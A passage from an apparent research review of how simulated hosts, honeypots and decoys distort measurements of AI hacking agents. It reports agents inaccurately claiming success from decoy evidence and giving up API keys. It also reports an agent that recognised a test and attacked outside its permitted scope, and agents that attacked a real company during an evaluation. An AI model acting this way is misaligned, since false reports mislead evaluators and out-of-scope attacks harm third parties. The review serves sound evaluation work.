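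Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement: 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. If the people used each label about as often as the model did, kappa is roughly 0.87 for consistency and 0.78 for authenticity. That makes GPT-5.4-mini a fairly good substitute for human judges of Sonnet's output. But the researchers didn't check its scores for Cowrie or any other system, and a 9% disagreement rate is larger than many of the differences between systems. For example, Doubao 1.5 scored 0.19 for authenticity and Cowrie scored 0.17, a difference too small to show which is more authentic.

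The usefulness score is also a doubtful guide for evaluators, because the judge assigned it without seeing the reference output. A reply could therefore earn points for concrete but invented technical details. Such details suit a honeypot's owner, who wants to keep attackers interested, but they may mislead the AI in a test of hacking ability.

The abstract also reports that authenticity declines as the interaction gets deeper. GPT-5.1's authenticity fell from 0.35 on the first command to 0.22 on the third, but the third command always queries hardware, and driver versions may be harder to guess than addresses. Cowrie's authenticity also fell, from 0.21 to 0.15, even though Cowrie doesn't use a prompt that grows longer with each command. Putting the hardware commands first in half the sequences would have helped to separate the effect of depth from the effect of command type.

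Wang and colleagues fixed all the commands in advance, which gives every system the same test but can create a situation that an agent would avoid. For example, the second command might name wlan0 because the reference machine has that interface, even though the simulated host's first reply listed only eth0. An agent would have queried eth0, but the fixed command forces the host either to describe an interface it didn't list or to print an error that won't match the reference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that later commands can name items chosen when they built the dataset, but they don't report how many failures this caused. Such failures could make the consistency scores too low. On the other hand, an agent that sends dozens of commands gives a simulated host many more chances to contradict itself than the test's three commands do.

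The benchmark has no authenticity score for a second real machine. Two healthy Linux computers have different addresses, drivers and services, so a real one might also score below 1. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the gap between 0.30 and 1 is due to the simulator.

Simulated hosts that explicitly store and update their state might also do better, but Wang and colleagues tested none. *LLMHoney* keeps a record of files and processes outside the model. Malhotra reports that its replies stayed consistent with the known files and users, but mostly tested commands in isolation. Longer reasoning is less promising. Turning on thinking mode lowered Qwen3-0.6B's consistency from 0.19 to 0.10 and barely changed the larger Qwen3 models' scores.

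### What a comparison of text leaves out

Bridges and colleagues sort the faults that reveal a system is a decoy into four groups. More realistic text only partly fixes the faults in each group.

"Contents and posture" covers the machine's files, accounts and services, and whether they fit the kind of machine it is supposed to be. A language model can write believable files, but the computer that runs the decoy determines which ports are open and how the network stack (the software that builds and handles packets) behaves.

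A machine's behaviour includes the timing of its output as well as the wording. A language model can adapt its replies to the context, but it doesn't reproduce real-time behaviour, such as the continuously updated list of processes that the `top` command displays. Most of the models in *LLMHoney* took two to four seconds per command, and one averaged 13 seconds. ReconPotBench doesn't score response times.

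Simulated hosts lack some functions of real machines, and this is their most serious problem as a test of hacking ability. A simulated download, for example, produces no network traffic, and interactive programs such as the text editor vim tend to fail. An evaluator therefore can't use a purely simulated host to test whether an agent can install a working tool or move data out of a network.

The last group, feature synthesis, uses machine learning to combine many small signs that a target is not a real machine. Fixing one fault may therefore make little difference, because the others remain.

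Along with any text it prints, a Linux command returns an exit status, a number that indicates whether it succeeded. A script that continues only if the previous step succeeded uses this number and may ignore the text. *ShIOEnv* (2025) observes that earlier language-model simulators mostly aimed at plausible interaction rather than predicting the exact output, exit status and lasting changes to the system.

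ReconPotBench avoids many of these difficulties because its commands only retrieve information. Its scores therefore cover a part of an attack that generated text can simulate relatively well.

### From similarity to success

Similarity scores are useful for choosing between simulated hosts and for finding their weak points. For example, an evaluator who wants an agent to map a network could reasonably reject Sonnet 4.6 as a simulated host based on its routing and DNS scores alone. The scores can also indicate whether people will find a reply believable. In a study by Weber and colleagues, reviewed by Bridges and colleagues, five graduate students judged more than 1,400 of GPT-3.5's replies and found 52% convincing. Similarity in meaning to the real output strongly predicted their verdicts.

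Such a score is hard to convert into an error in the success rate. If an evaluator treated every mismatch as an error, with a mismatch rate of 70% per reply, the coupling bound would reach 0.97 after three replies and rule out almost nothing.

Two decoys whose output is about equally similar to a real machine's can also differ greatly in how far an attack gets. Bridges and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Ragsdale and Boppana compared replies character by character and found a GPT-based decoy only slightly better than Cowrie. Ragsdale and Boppana then ran sequences of attack commands until one failed. Cowrie often failed within the first few commands, while the GPT-based decoy lasted longer. Lasting longer doesn't prove that the decoy's replies were accurate, because a decoy that accepted every command would let any attack run to the end.

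Training on simulated replies can help an agent more when the replies are deliberately unrepresentative. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team reported larger gains from training agents on a language model's replies than from training them in real environments alone. The tasks were mostly ordinary tool use and search, not hacking. Some of the benefit came from making the simulated environment awkward on purpose, for example by returning partial results so that the agent had to take extra steps. This may be good training, but in a test it would make the agent look less capable than it is.

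None of these scores shows whether simulated output overstates or understates an agent's hacking ability. The agent in the routing example might waste its remaining budget on a network that doesn't exist, or it might report a break-in on an invented machine there. To find out, an evaluator has to let the agent react to the replies and check the outcome on a working system, as Vero and colleagues did with their functional tests.

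## The same agents tested on decoys and on real targets

For Honeyval, Vero and colleagues ran the same AI agents against simulated web applications and against working versions of those applications. This shows how agents react to imperfect replies, which comparing text can't show. But no attack on the simulated versions can succeed, so Honeyval has no decoy success rate to compare with its success rate on real software.

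### Sixteen applications, each in three forms

The 16 applications are small back-end services, which answer requests from other programs over the web. They include a calculator, a forum, a shopping cart and a login service. All of them come from BaxBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can write secure code.

Each application has a set of tests for ordinary use and a written specification of the requests it accepts and the replies it should give. It comes in three forms. Two are working Python implementations that follow the specification, but one of them contains a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The third is a simulated host, where a language model reads the specification and makes up a reply to each request.

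The agent has one goal in each application. It must delete a database table in six of them, get a script onto the server in four, change an administrator's password in three, and steal data from users' browsers in three.

In the main task, an agent attacks the simulated host. In the control task for agents, it attacks the two working implementations and should break into the flawed one and give up on the secure one. In the control task for decoys, the researchers run the tests for ordinary use against the simulated host. Neither the agent's instructions nor the decoy's change between tasks, so an agent can't prepare differently for a real application. Vero and colleagues ran each experiment five times and limited each run to $10.

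The four agents combine two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two kinds of software. Each model ran in a simple program that the researchers wrote and, separately, in its developer's own coding agent, Gemini CLI or Claude Code.

### How well the decoys imitated the applications

The table shows results for the five language models that played the applications. The last two columns average over the four attacking agents.

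| Model behind the decoy | Tests for ordinary use passed | Median delay per reply | Mean requests per attack | Runs in which the agent reported a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 3.3 s | 70.4 | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.3% | 13.7 s | 71.7 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 3.7 s | 77.7 | 21% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 76.2% | 9.6 s | 81.7 | 33% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 71.2% | 4.3 s | 90.9 | 21% |

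These pass rates are far higher than in ReconPotBench, where about 30% of replies matched a real machine's. The specification probably explains much of the difference, because it determines most of what a small web application should return, whereas the simulated Linux machines in ReconPotBench had no information about which network they were on.

Agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to these decoys and 30.7 to simple rule-based ones. Vero and colleagues treat longer attacks as better because a honeypot's owner learns more from them. The number is harder for an evaluator to interpret, because some of those 78.5 requests may be wasted effort that a real application would not have caused. In the table, decoys that did worse on the tests for ordinary use received more requests. Five decoys are too few to establish a trend, but one is plausible because agents may retry after a wrong or confusing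 reply.

The table shows no clear relation between a decoy's pass rate and how often agents suspected it. The GPT 5.4 Nano decoy failed more than a quarter of the tests, yet agents reported it less often than the Claude Haiku 4.5 decoy. A relation does appear when the pass rates differ more. To make the Gemini 3 Flash decoy cheaper, Vero and colleagues left out the earlier conversation whenever a classifier judged it unnecessary. The pass rate fell from 97% to 61%, and Gemini CLI's detection rate rose from 38% to 66%. Both versions of Trapster, an existing decoy framework, passed 11% of the tests or fewer, and Gemini CLI reported them in at least 97% of runs.

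A decoy running DiffusionGemma answered faster than one running Gemini 3 Flash in the same experiment (0.6 seconds versus 2.5) but passed fewer of the tests (89% versus 97%). Its speed did not make up for its worse replies, and Gemini CLI reported it in 50% of runs, compared with 38% for the Gemini 3 Flash decoy.

### Success on the working applications

Vero and colleagues measured success on the flawed implementations under three sets of instructions. The first told the agent only to exploit the application. The second added that the target might be a honeypot and let the agent report this and leave. The third also told the agent to hide its intentions. Each success rate below covers 80 runs, five on each application.

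| Agent | Exploit only | With honeypot warning | With warning and told to hide | Honeypot reports on the five decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' program, Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 58.8% | 52.5% | 15–28% |
| Researchers' program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 3–19% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.2% | 88.8% | 86.2% | 38–60% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 4–31% |

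Scores also depend heavily on the software that runs the model. With the honeypot warning, both models scored 30 percentage points higher in their developers' coding agents than in the researchers' program, though some of that difference may come from the programs' different limits on time and steps. An evaluator who compared one program's score on a decoy with another program's score on a real system could easily mistake a difference between the programs for a difference between decoys and real targets.

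The agents were given the full specification, which a real attacker often lacks. In a separate experiment, Gemini CLI succeeded against 86% of the flawed applications with the specification, 89% with only the names of the addresses that accept requests, and 85% with no documentation. Working without documentation cost more but hardly affected success on applications this small.

### Why Honeyval gives no transfer gap

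Honeyval lacks a success rate on decoys, and better imitation would not provide one. The simulated host works from the specification, which the secure and flawed implementations both satisfy. They differ by a flaw in code that the decoy doesn't have. A decoy that passed every test for ordinary use would therefore match both equally well, even though Claude Code broke into the flawed versions in 98.8% of runs and should never break into the secure ones.

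Honeyval's results allow a rough estimate of how much suspicion might distort a score. With the honeypot warning, Claude Code failed in only 1 of its 80 runs on flawed applications, so suspicion prevented at most one success there. On the decoys, it reported a honeypot in 4% to 31% of runs, depending on the model behind the decoy. If an exploitable test target looked as suspicious as these decoys, and every run in which Claude Code reported a honeypot would otherwise have succeeded, its measured success rate could be up to 31 percentage points too low.

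That is a worst case and probably an overestimate. An agent that can't get into a target has more time to become suspicious of it, and failing gives it another reason to. If the stand-in had been exploitable, Claude Code might often have succeeded before it had any doubts.

Gemini CLI's false-alarm rate of 26% on working applications suggests that this effect could be large. In the same experiment, it broke into 86% of the flawed ones. If half of the runs were on secure applications and the agent never reported a honeypot after a success, it raised false alarms on at most 14% of the flawed applications and therefore on at least 38% of the secure ones. It reported the decoy as a honeypot in 33% of runs. Under these assumptions, the decoy aroused no more suspicion than a real application that the agent couldn't break into. The fair comparison for an unexploitable decoy is therefore a secure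 application.

Neither Honeyval nor any experiment below scores the same agent on a simulated host and a matching real one with the same test of success, so they don't measure the transfer gap for simulated hosts.

### Adding decoys to a target that can be exploited

Other experiments place decoys beside a real target that the agent can break into, and count successes on the real target. These success rates measure something different, namely how much decoys change an agent's success against everything else on the network. This matters to evaluators because a range without decoys may overstate what an agent would achieve on a network that has them.

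In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked an agent running a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to export records from a mock web service. At baseline, a debugging page leaked a valid key to the records. The hardened condition removed the page. The decoy condition restored it with a fake key, and any agent that used the key lost access to the service.

| Condition | Thefts | 95% interval for the theft rate | Agent lost access |
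|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 of 20 | 84–100% | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | 0 of 20 | 0–16% | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with decoy | 0 of 20 | 0–16% | 19 of 20 |

In the hardened condition, closing the leak was enough to stop the thefts. Adding the decoy also closed the leak, because the fake key replaced the real one, so without the hardened condition the decoy would seem to have prevented every theft. Ghifiardi concludes that hardening prevented the thefts, while the decoy detected the attacker and cut it off.

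With the leak closed, the agent had no known way to get the records, so the experiment couldn't measure whether decoys prevent thefts. That would take a condition with both the real leak and a decoy. Ghifiardi had tried this earlier with a 9.7-billion-parameter model, in one session with fixed decoys and one with adaptive decoys. Both times the model ignored the decoys and stole the records within six requests.

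That model's only failure came in the session without decoys, where it found the key but kept trying the wrong address until time ran out. In a later trial, several agents running the same model sent 90 export requests to an address that didn't exist. An evaluator who saw only that nothing was stolen might have credited the defence. Ghifiardi therefore recorded every use of the fake key and every refused request, to distinguish failures caused by the defence from those caused by the agent.

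*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight publicly available hacking agents on an application with a decoy address and a separate, real SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands to the database. The decoy adapted its replies to the agent's behaviour and eventually tried to get the agent to hand over its API key, the password for its own language model. Each agent ran with two models, three times per condition. The real flaw was open in every condition, so the difference in success reflects the decoy alone.

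Without a decoy, the agents retrieved a planted flag through the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%). With AgentTrap, they did so in 38 (79.2%). The researchers also tried a decoy that always gave the same reply and one that escalated after a fixed number of requests. Their results add up to 44 successes with the first and 43 with the second.

Few of the agents had a drop in success rate close to the average of 17 percentage points. CAI and PentestAgent, both running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded in 5 of 6 runs without AgentTrap. With it, they succeeded in none and gave up their API keys in all six. The other 14 combinations of agent and model succeeded in 41 of 42 runs without AgentTrap and 38 of 42 with it. Four agents, including Claude Code, succeeded every time in both conditions, so an evaluator who tested only those four would have found no effect.

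With three runs per combination, small changes mean little. PentestGPT running Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in two of three runs without a decoy, none with the fixed reply, all three with the fixed escalation and two with AgentTrap.

### When decoys use up the budget

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with *AgentSnare*, a decoy that expands as the agent explores it. They tested four attacking models on 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities. Each model had three attempts per application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt, and an application counted as exploited if any attempt succeeded. The table compares AgentSnare with Cowrie and HoneyLLMd, an adaptive decoy whose replies come from GPT-5.4-mini.

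| Attacking model | No decoy | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 15 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 of 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 15 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All four | 29 of 60 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

Even Cowrie, with its rule-based replies, cut successes by a third. But 13 fixed lures, such as misleading files, made no difference, and the models still exploited 29 of 60. They usually dropped a lure after one or two checks, or ignored it because it didn't fit what they were trying.

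The real applications were equally vulnerable throughout. Half of the models' tool calls went to AgentSnare, which probably explains part of the fall. A model with a larger budget might do better, though Wang, Zhao and colleagues did not vary the budget.

Decoys can also hide differences in skill between models. Without decoys, Opus 4.6 exploited ten more applications than GPT-5.4. With AgentSnare, both models scored zero, although neither model's skill had changed.

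The researchers also tested whether a decoy works better when it keeps a consistent record of its own state. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash exploited 6 of 15 applications without a decoy. It exploited 4 when GPT-6 Luna wrote the decoy's replies one at a time, and 1 when a separate program stored the invented files, accounts and other facts and kept later replies consistent with them. A difference of three applications is small, but it suggests that contradictions in a decoy's replies affect what agents do as well as how realistic a transcript looks.

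An agent facing many machines also has to decide which ones to focus on. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) mixed 8 decoys with 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. They gave an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini a budget of between $1 and $5. With $5, the agent confirmed access to an average of 2.33 genuine machines when it chose targets at random, 3.00 when it divided the budget equally, and 3.66 when it ranked the machines by how genuine they seemed, how serious their flaws were and how much it had already spent on them. With $1, all three methods averaged 0.33.

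The model was the same in every case and could break into at most four of the genuine machines, so the differences came from how it used its budget. Each average covers only three episodes. The decoys were also designed to differ from the genuine machines in a way the agent's tools could check, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere. Still, a test against one machine at a time would not measure an attacker's skill at dividing its budget among targets.

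### A working copy beside the real application

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison, though its stand-in is a working clone of the application, not a simulated host. The defence it tests places lures around a real application. Once a visitor takes a lure, or sends what looks like an attack on a part the defenders expected to be vulnerable, the defence sends all of that visitor's later requests to the clone. An exploit that would have worked on the real application can therefore still work on the clone. The same grading program checks both the application and the clone.

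The main attacker was ARTEX running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is an open-source framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Without the defence, it broke into the real application in 20 of 40 tasks. With the fuller version of the defence, it broke into the clone in 21 of 40 tasks and never into the real application. On 20 new tasks, it succeeded 15 times on the real application and 14 times on the clone.

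ARTEX did not succeed on exactly the same tasks in both conditions, although the totals were close. Among the 37 tasks with usable results from both, it succeeded only on the real application in three and only on the clone in another three. If differences between the targets caused these mismatches, the clones gave three false failures and three false successes, which cancelled out in the totals. The mismatches could also be due to chance, because ARTEX attempted each task only once per condition and might have got a different result on a second attempt at the same target. By the usual approximation for paired results, the true difference in success rates could be as large as 13 percentage points in either direction.

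With the simpler version of the defence, ARTEX exploited the clone in 14 of the 40 tasks and in 12 of the 20 new tasks. Nine of the 40 had no valid run. The 12 successes, compared with 15 on the real application, are a gap of 15 percentage points, but with 20 tasks that could be chance.

The two conditions also differed in other ways. ARTEX had 1,500 seconds with the defence and 1,200 without it, although the defence also slowed some replies by 2 to 4 seconds. ARTEX kept a database of its findings between tasks, and in 147 of 176 runs its tools returned records from other tasks. Roh and colleagues therefore don't claim that exploits were equally likely to work with and without the defence. Their results still make it unlikely that moving to a clone drastically changed ARTEX's success.

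### Agents that report false results

If an evaluator can't inspect the target and scores an attack from the agent's own report, the score can be wrong. Roh and colleagues planted fake secrets among their lures and checked what ARTEX wrote about them. In 30 of 110 valid runs, it reported a fake secret as a genuine finding. In 20 of those 30, it had no working exploit on either the real application or the clone, so a lure was the only basis for its claimed success.

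In seven further runs, ARTEX questioned the planted value in its findings or report, usually after checking whether a page behaved consistently. But noticing one lure didn't reliably protect it from others. In five runs, it labelled one item a decoy and reported another planted value as genuine in the same document. In one of these, it concluded from a failed login that an administrator's password was fake, then reported a planted key from the same file.

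The instructions had told ARTEX to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 had similar instructions and never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs. The problem therefore varies a lot between agents, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to all of them. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the researchers extracted only one value per run and judged whether each report treated it as real in a single pass, with a language model's help.

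False reports were even more common with AgentSnare. The four attacking models claimed 724 times to have completed their tasks, but every claim was false because no model exploited a real application. Wang, Zhao and colleagues traced 648 of the claims to evidence from the decoy. With Cowrie, the models made only 294 claims but exploited the real application in 19 of the 60 combinations of model and application. Counting claims would therefore have given the models a higher score with AgentSnare than with Cowrie.

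These agents may not have been dishonest. When a fake database returns a fake password, the agent receives what looks like proof and includes it in its report.

### What the agent takes the target to be

An agent may act differently depending on whether it thinks a target is a honeypot, an exercise or a company's live server. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". This overlaps with suspicion of honeypots but can have the opposite effect on a score. An agent that suspects a honeypot has a reason to leave, because continuing would expose it for no gain, while an agent that thinks it is being tested may keep going because it seems to be expected to succeed.

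Honeyval tests agents on the same applications under three sets of instructions. Because only the instructions change, this comes close to an experiment on suspicion. With the honeypot warning, both agents running Claude did better and both running Gemini did slightly worse. Also telling agents to hide their intentions lowered three of the four scores.

Chance may account for much of this. For Sonnet in the researchers' program, Vero and colleagues report standard deviations of 12.0 points without the warning and 8.8 with it, compared with the 14-point rise. The warning also both raised the possibility of a honeypot and gave the agent permission to stop. It didn't make an agent believe that any particular application was fake.

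Changing how a target describes itself had clearer effects. Vero and colleagues instructed some decoys to assure any attacker that the application was secure. These decoys still passed 84% of the tests for ordinary use, but the average attack grew from 78.5 requests to 101.9, and agents reported a honeypot in 45% of runs, up from 24%. So two decoys can handle ordinary requests equally well and still lead an agent to behave quite differently.

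Claims of authorisation seem to have mattered less. An early version of Honeyval's instructions described an authorised security assessment for educational purposes. Vero and colleagues removed those words after finding that they did not affect how often agents refused.

Looking for deception didn't get an attacker past AgentSnare either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested Rouxii, an agent that keeps checking whether its target is a decoy and changes its plans accordingly. Running GPT-5.4, it exploited 3 of the 15 applications when there was no decoy and none when AgentSnare was in place. Of its completion claims, 78% rested on decoy evidence, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4 in an agent without these checks.

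Recognising a test can also make an agent try things it otherwise might not. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. Agents in the reproduction often wrote that their task was artificial. They most often inferred that it was impossible and was meant to test whether they would make up an answer. One agent, running GLM 5.2, concluded that it was in a constructed capability test and then tried creative attacks outside the permitted scope.

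If such an attack worked, it could raise the agent's measured success above what it would achieve against a system it believed was real. But we can't tell from one transcript how often this happens. The researchers think awareness probably affected their results but wasn't the main explanation. They also note that OpenAI's agents had recognised a well-known public evaluation during the original incident but attacked Hugging Face anyway.

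## Agents trained in abstract simulators and run on virtual machines

In an older line of research, researchers run the same agent on both a simulated target and working machines. They train a small neural network by reinforcement learning in an abstract simulator, then connect it to a network of virtual machines to see whether its choices still work.

Testing a simulator-trained agent on virtual machines measures only part of the gap between the simulator and real systems. The rest is the gap between the virtual machines and real systems. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of simulated attacks, 80% of attacks on virtual machines and 50% of attacks on companies' networks. An experiment with virtual machines would find a gap of 10 percentage points, although the full gap is 40.

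Researchers train agents in simulators because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz and Kurniawati, 2019) introduced the Network Attack Simulator (NASim) and described the computing power that virtual machines need as their main disadvantage. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) extended NASim. A training run of 200 rounds took about 20 hours on two processor cores and covered roughly 41 million actions. At one second per action, the same run on a single network of virtual machines would have taken more than 15 months.

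### One scan in the simulator and on a machine

NASimEmu's simulator stores each machine as a list of values, including its address, whether the agent has discovered or compromised it, the agent's level of access, the operating system, and the services it runs. The agent chooses from seven kinds of action: four scans, two kinds of attack, and one that ends the attempt. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent earns a reward only for gaining privileged access to a machine with sensitive data.

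NASimEmu also has an emulator that uses Metasploit, a common security testing toolkit, to carry out the same actions on virtual machines. The table traces one service scan from the log that Janisch and colleagues published.

| | Simulator | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| State before the scan | Host (1, 0) is reachable and not compromised; its services are unknown to the agent | A Windows machine at 192.168.1.100 runs a web server and a search database |
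| Action | `ServiceScan` on host (1, 0) | A scan of four ports, then requests to the web server for folder names from a list |
| Chance of success | 1.00 | No fixed value; it depends on the network and the tools |
| Reply | Two of six services are "true" and the rest "false" | Open ports and two folders, `uploads` and `wordpress`, which the emulator converts into the same true-or-false values |
| Reward | A small penalty for taking a step | No equivalent |

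The emulator converts the agent's choice into commands, and converts their output into the kind of values the agent saw in training. The experiment therefore tests the agent's choice of actions, but not its ability to write commands or interpret output.

Some of the simulator's other simplifications directly affect whether an attack succeeds. An exploit works whenever the right service is running, but a real service may be patched or unusually configured, so the simulator would produce false successes. The agent also can't store or reuse passwords it finds, which would produce false failures on networks where a password opens the next machine. Firewalls in the simulator allow either all traffic between two parts of the network or none, and there is no active defender.

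### Seventeen steps on a ten-host network

Janisch and colleagues trained an agent in the simulator and ran it on 10 virtual hosts, including a router and the attacker's own machine. They followed it for 17 steps, leaving out a few pointless scans, until it gained privileged access to a machine with sensitive data.

Connections were sometimes unreliable and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason, neither of which happened in the simulator. The agent got past both problems by repeating the action, which worked because the failures were temporary. It usually made the same choice again because it had no memory and a failed action left its list of values unchanged. Against a patched service, it could therefore repeat a failing exploit until it ran out of steps.

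Janisch and colleagues conclude that the simulator is realistic, but one successful run can't establish that, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The paper is also inconsistent about the layout of the emulated network. According to the main text, the agent had trained on that layout, but according to the appendix, the layout was more complex and new to the agent.

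The virtual machines also had the same patterns as the simulator. In the researchers' scenarios, every machine with sensitive data runs the MySQL database, while only some of the others do. The agent broke into a machine running MySQL, and Janisch and colleagues suggest that it was following this clue. The clue worked on the virtual machines because the researchers generated them from the same kind of scenario. It might not work on a company's network, and this experiment couldn't have revealed that.

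Other projects have tried different ways to narrow the gap between simulators and machines. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes CyGIL, which generates its simulator automatically from records of activity on an emulated network. *NASimJax* (2026) varies the network between training episodes, which makes it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising one layout. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) focuses on matching the simulator's states and actions to the target's when the two differ.

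### Training on randomised machines

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) built virtual machines for 20 known vulnerabilities. For each one, they set up an original machine and three altered machines, which had the same flaw but differed in details such as ports, services and operating-system versions. They trained an agent on the original machine, then measured its success rate on the altered ones without further training.

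The researchers compared two existing methods with their own, called GAP. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and April is an earlier system by some of the same researchers. GAP adds a simulator. The agent saves its scan results from the original machine in a file, which serves as a simulated copy of that machine. A language model then writes variations of the file, for example by moving a web application to an unusual port and changing its version number. The agent trains on these variations before it attacks the altered machines.

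This technique, called domain randomisation, comes from robotics. If the simulated environments vary enough, the real one should look like another variation. GAP combines it with meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks.

| Method | Success on altered machines | Average reward lost compared with the original machine |
|---|---|---|
| April | 14% | 990 |
| PPO | 44% | 624 |
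| GAP, 3 randomised environments | 83% | 172 |
| GAP, 5 randomised environments | 92% | 52 |
| GAP, 8 randomised environments | 91% | 61 |

A successful break-in earned 1,000 points, so April lost nearly the value of a break-in per attempt.

PPO and April trained on a working virtual machine and then failed on other working virtual machines with the same flaw, so the two low success rates don't measure a gap between a simulator and a machine. Zhou and colleagues say such agents come to rely on incidental details of the machine they practised on, which happened here even though that machine ran real software.

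GAP's 92% is closer to a test of simulated training, but its agent had also practised on the original machine. The researchers altered the test machines in much the same ways as the language model varied the simulated ones, so the agent might do worse on targets that differ in other ways. GAP also introduced randomisation and meta-learning together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

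Zhou and colleagues use virtual machines as "surrogate real-world environments" throughout the study. They admit that these are somewhat idealised, with no honeypots and none of the complications that network protocols can cause. They also chose vulnerabilities with reliable exploits, so the agent mainly had to identify the flaw and select the matching tool.

### Virtualisation and task modelling

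Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between a simulator and a real network into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers differences in the network, its machines, and the people who use or attack them. The modelling gap comes from the way designers turn the problem into a learning task: how they divide time into steps, what they let the agent observe, which actions they offer, and what they reward.

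Moving an agent from NASimEmu's simulator to its emulator narrows the virtualisation gap, because the machines run real software, but doesn't close it, because nobody is using or defending the network. The modelling gap hardly changes, since the agent still has seven kinds of action, sees each service as true or false, and waits for one action to finish before choosing another.

Hicks and colleagues warn about "magic" observations, which a simulator can supply but nobody could obtain on a real network, such as a value showing a defending agent whether an attacker controls a machine. Simulators can also leak information to attacking agents. Janisch and colleagues mention observations whose size reveals how many machines the network contains, which a real attacker would have to find out.

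Another difficulty is that many simulators make attackers, defenders and users take turns, while on a real network they all act at once. A scan that takes one turn in the simulator may take minutes on real machines, and the network can change before it finishes.

These problems make transferring an agent laborious. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence research programme that tried to move an agent from the simulator PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a system of virtual machines and hardware. The programme had some success, but only after considerable engineering work.

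### Comparing rankings on a 37-machine network

A recent test of defending agents shows that a simulator can rank agents correctly but still mislead researchers about whether any of them is useful. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and ran them on a network of 37 virtual machines while an automated program attacked it. They collected 134 two-hour episodes. An agent could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It lost points for machines that the attacker took over and for machines that it disabled itself.

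One agent had trained with accurate alerts, and another with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones. The researchers compared both agents with a simple rule that reacted to every alert and with doing nothing. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same four approaches in the simulator. The two papers used different attackers and episode lengths, so the scores aren't comparable, but the rankings are informative.

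| Defender | Simulator, with 1% false and missed alerts | Range, exploratory attacker | Range, guided attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with false alerts | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Simple rule | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Agent trained with accurate alerts | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Doing nothing | 4th | 2nd | 1st |

The guided attacker took the fastest route to a payroll server, while the exploratory one chose its targets more randomly. The range results are for episodes with simulated users, and the order was the same without them.

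The simulator ranked the three active defenders in the correct order, but it ranked doing nothing last. On the range, doing nothing beat all three against the guided attacker. The ranking against the exploratory attacker is less certain, because there were only about eight episodes for each combination and the scores varied widely.

False alerts probably explain much of the difference. In each time step, the range produced false alerts for an average of 1.7% of possible attack steps when it had no users and 3.3% when it did, compared with 1% in training. Each false alert could lead a defender to disable a machine for no benefit. The guided attacker also took over few valuable machines, so ignoring it did little harm.

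A simulator for attacking agents could mislead an evaluator in a similar way. It might correctly show that one model is a better hacker than another but greatly overestimate both, suggesting that they would succeed on a real network when neither would.

Some of the mismatches came from faults in the range. In several rounds the attacking program wasn't working properly, and the researchers credited the defending agents with stopping it. They discovered the fault only by comparing the agents with a defender that did nothing, which also did well against the broken attacker. Another mistake left the attacker's first machine without monitoring software, so defenders could never remove the attacker completely, although they could in the simulator.

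Nyberg and colleagues did not formally check the simulator's predictions against the range. That would have required the same attacker in both, and the range's attacking program is difficult to reproduce in the simulator. They also trained their own attacking agent but tested it only in the simulator, where it reached its goals more efficiently than three simple search methods on 15 network layouts it hadn't seen before.

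### What applies to language-model agents

A language-model agent types commands and reads the output, so the modelling gap is far smaller than for an agent trained in an abstract simulator. It also usually hasn't trained on the test target. The 14% and 44% success rates in *Mind the Gap* are therefore poor estimates of how well a language model would handle an altered target.

The virtualisation gap remains, because it depends on the target. A language model could also exploit a simulator's artefacts without having trained on them. On a NASimEmu network, it might notice after a few machines that sensitive files are always on hosts with MySQL and stop searching the others. It may also have read about the target beforehand, since NASimEmu's machines come from Metasploitable and those in *Mind the Gap* from Vulhub, both public collections of deliberately vulnerable systems. A model trained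 on web text has probably seen descriptions of how to break into some of them. Either advantage could make measured success too high, but experiments with simulator-trained agents can't show how often this happens with language models.

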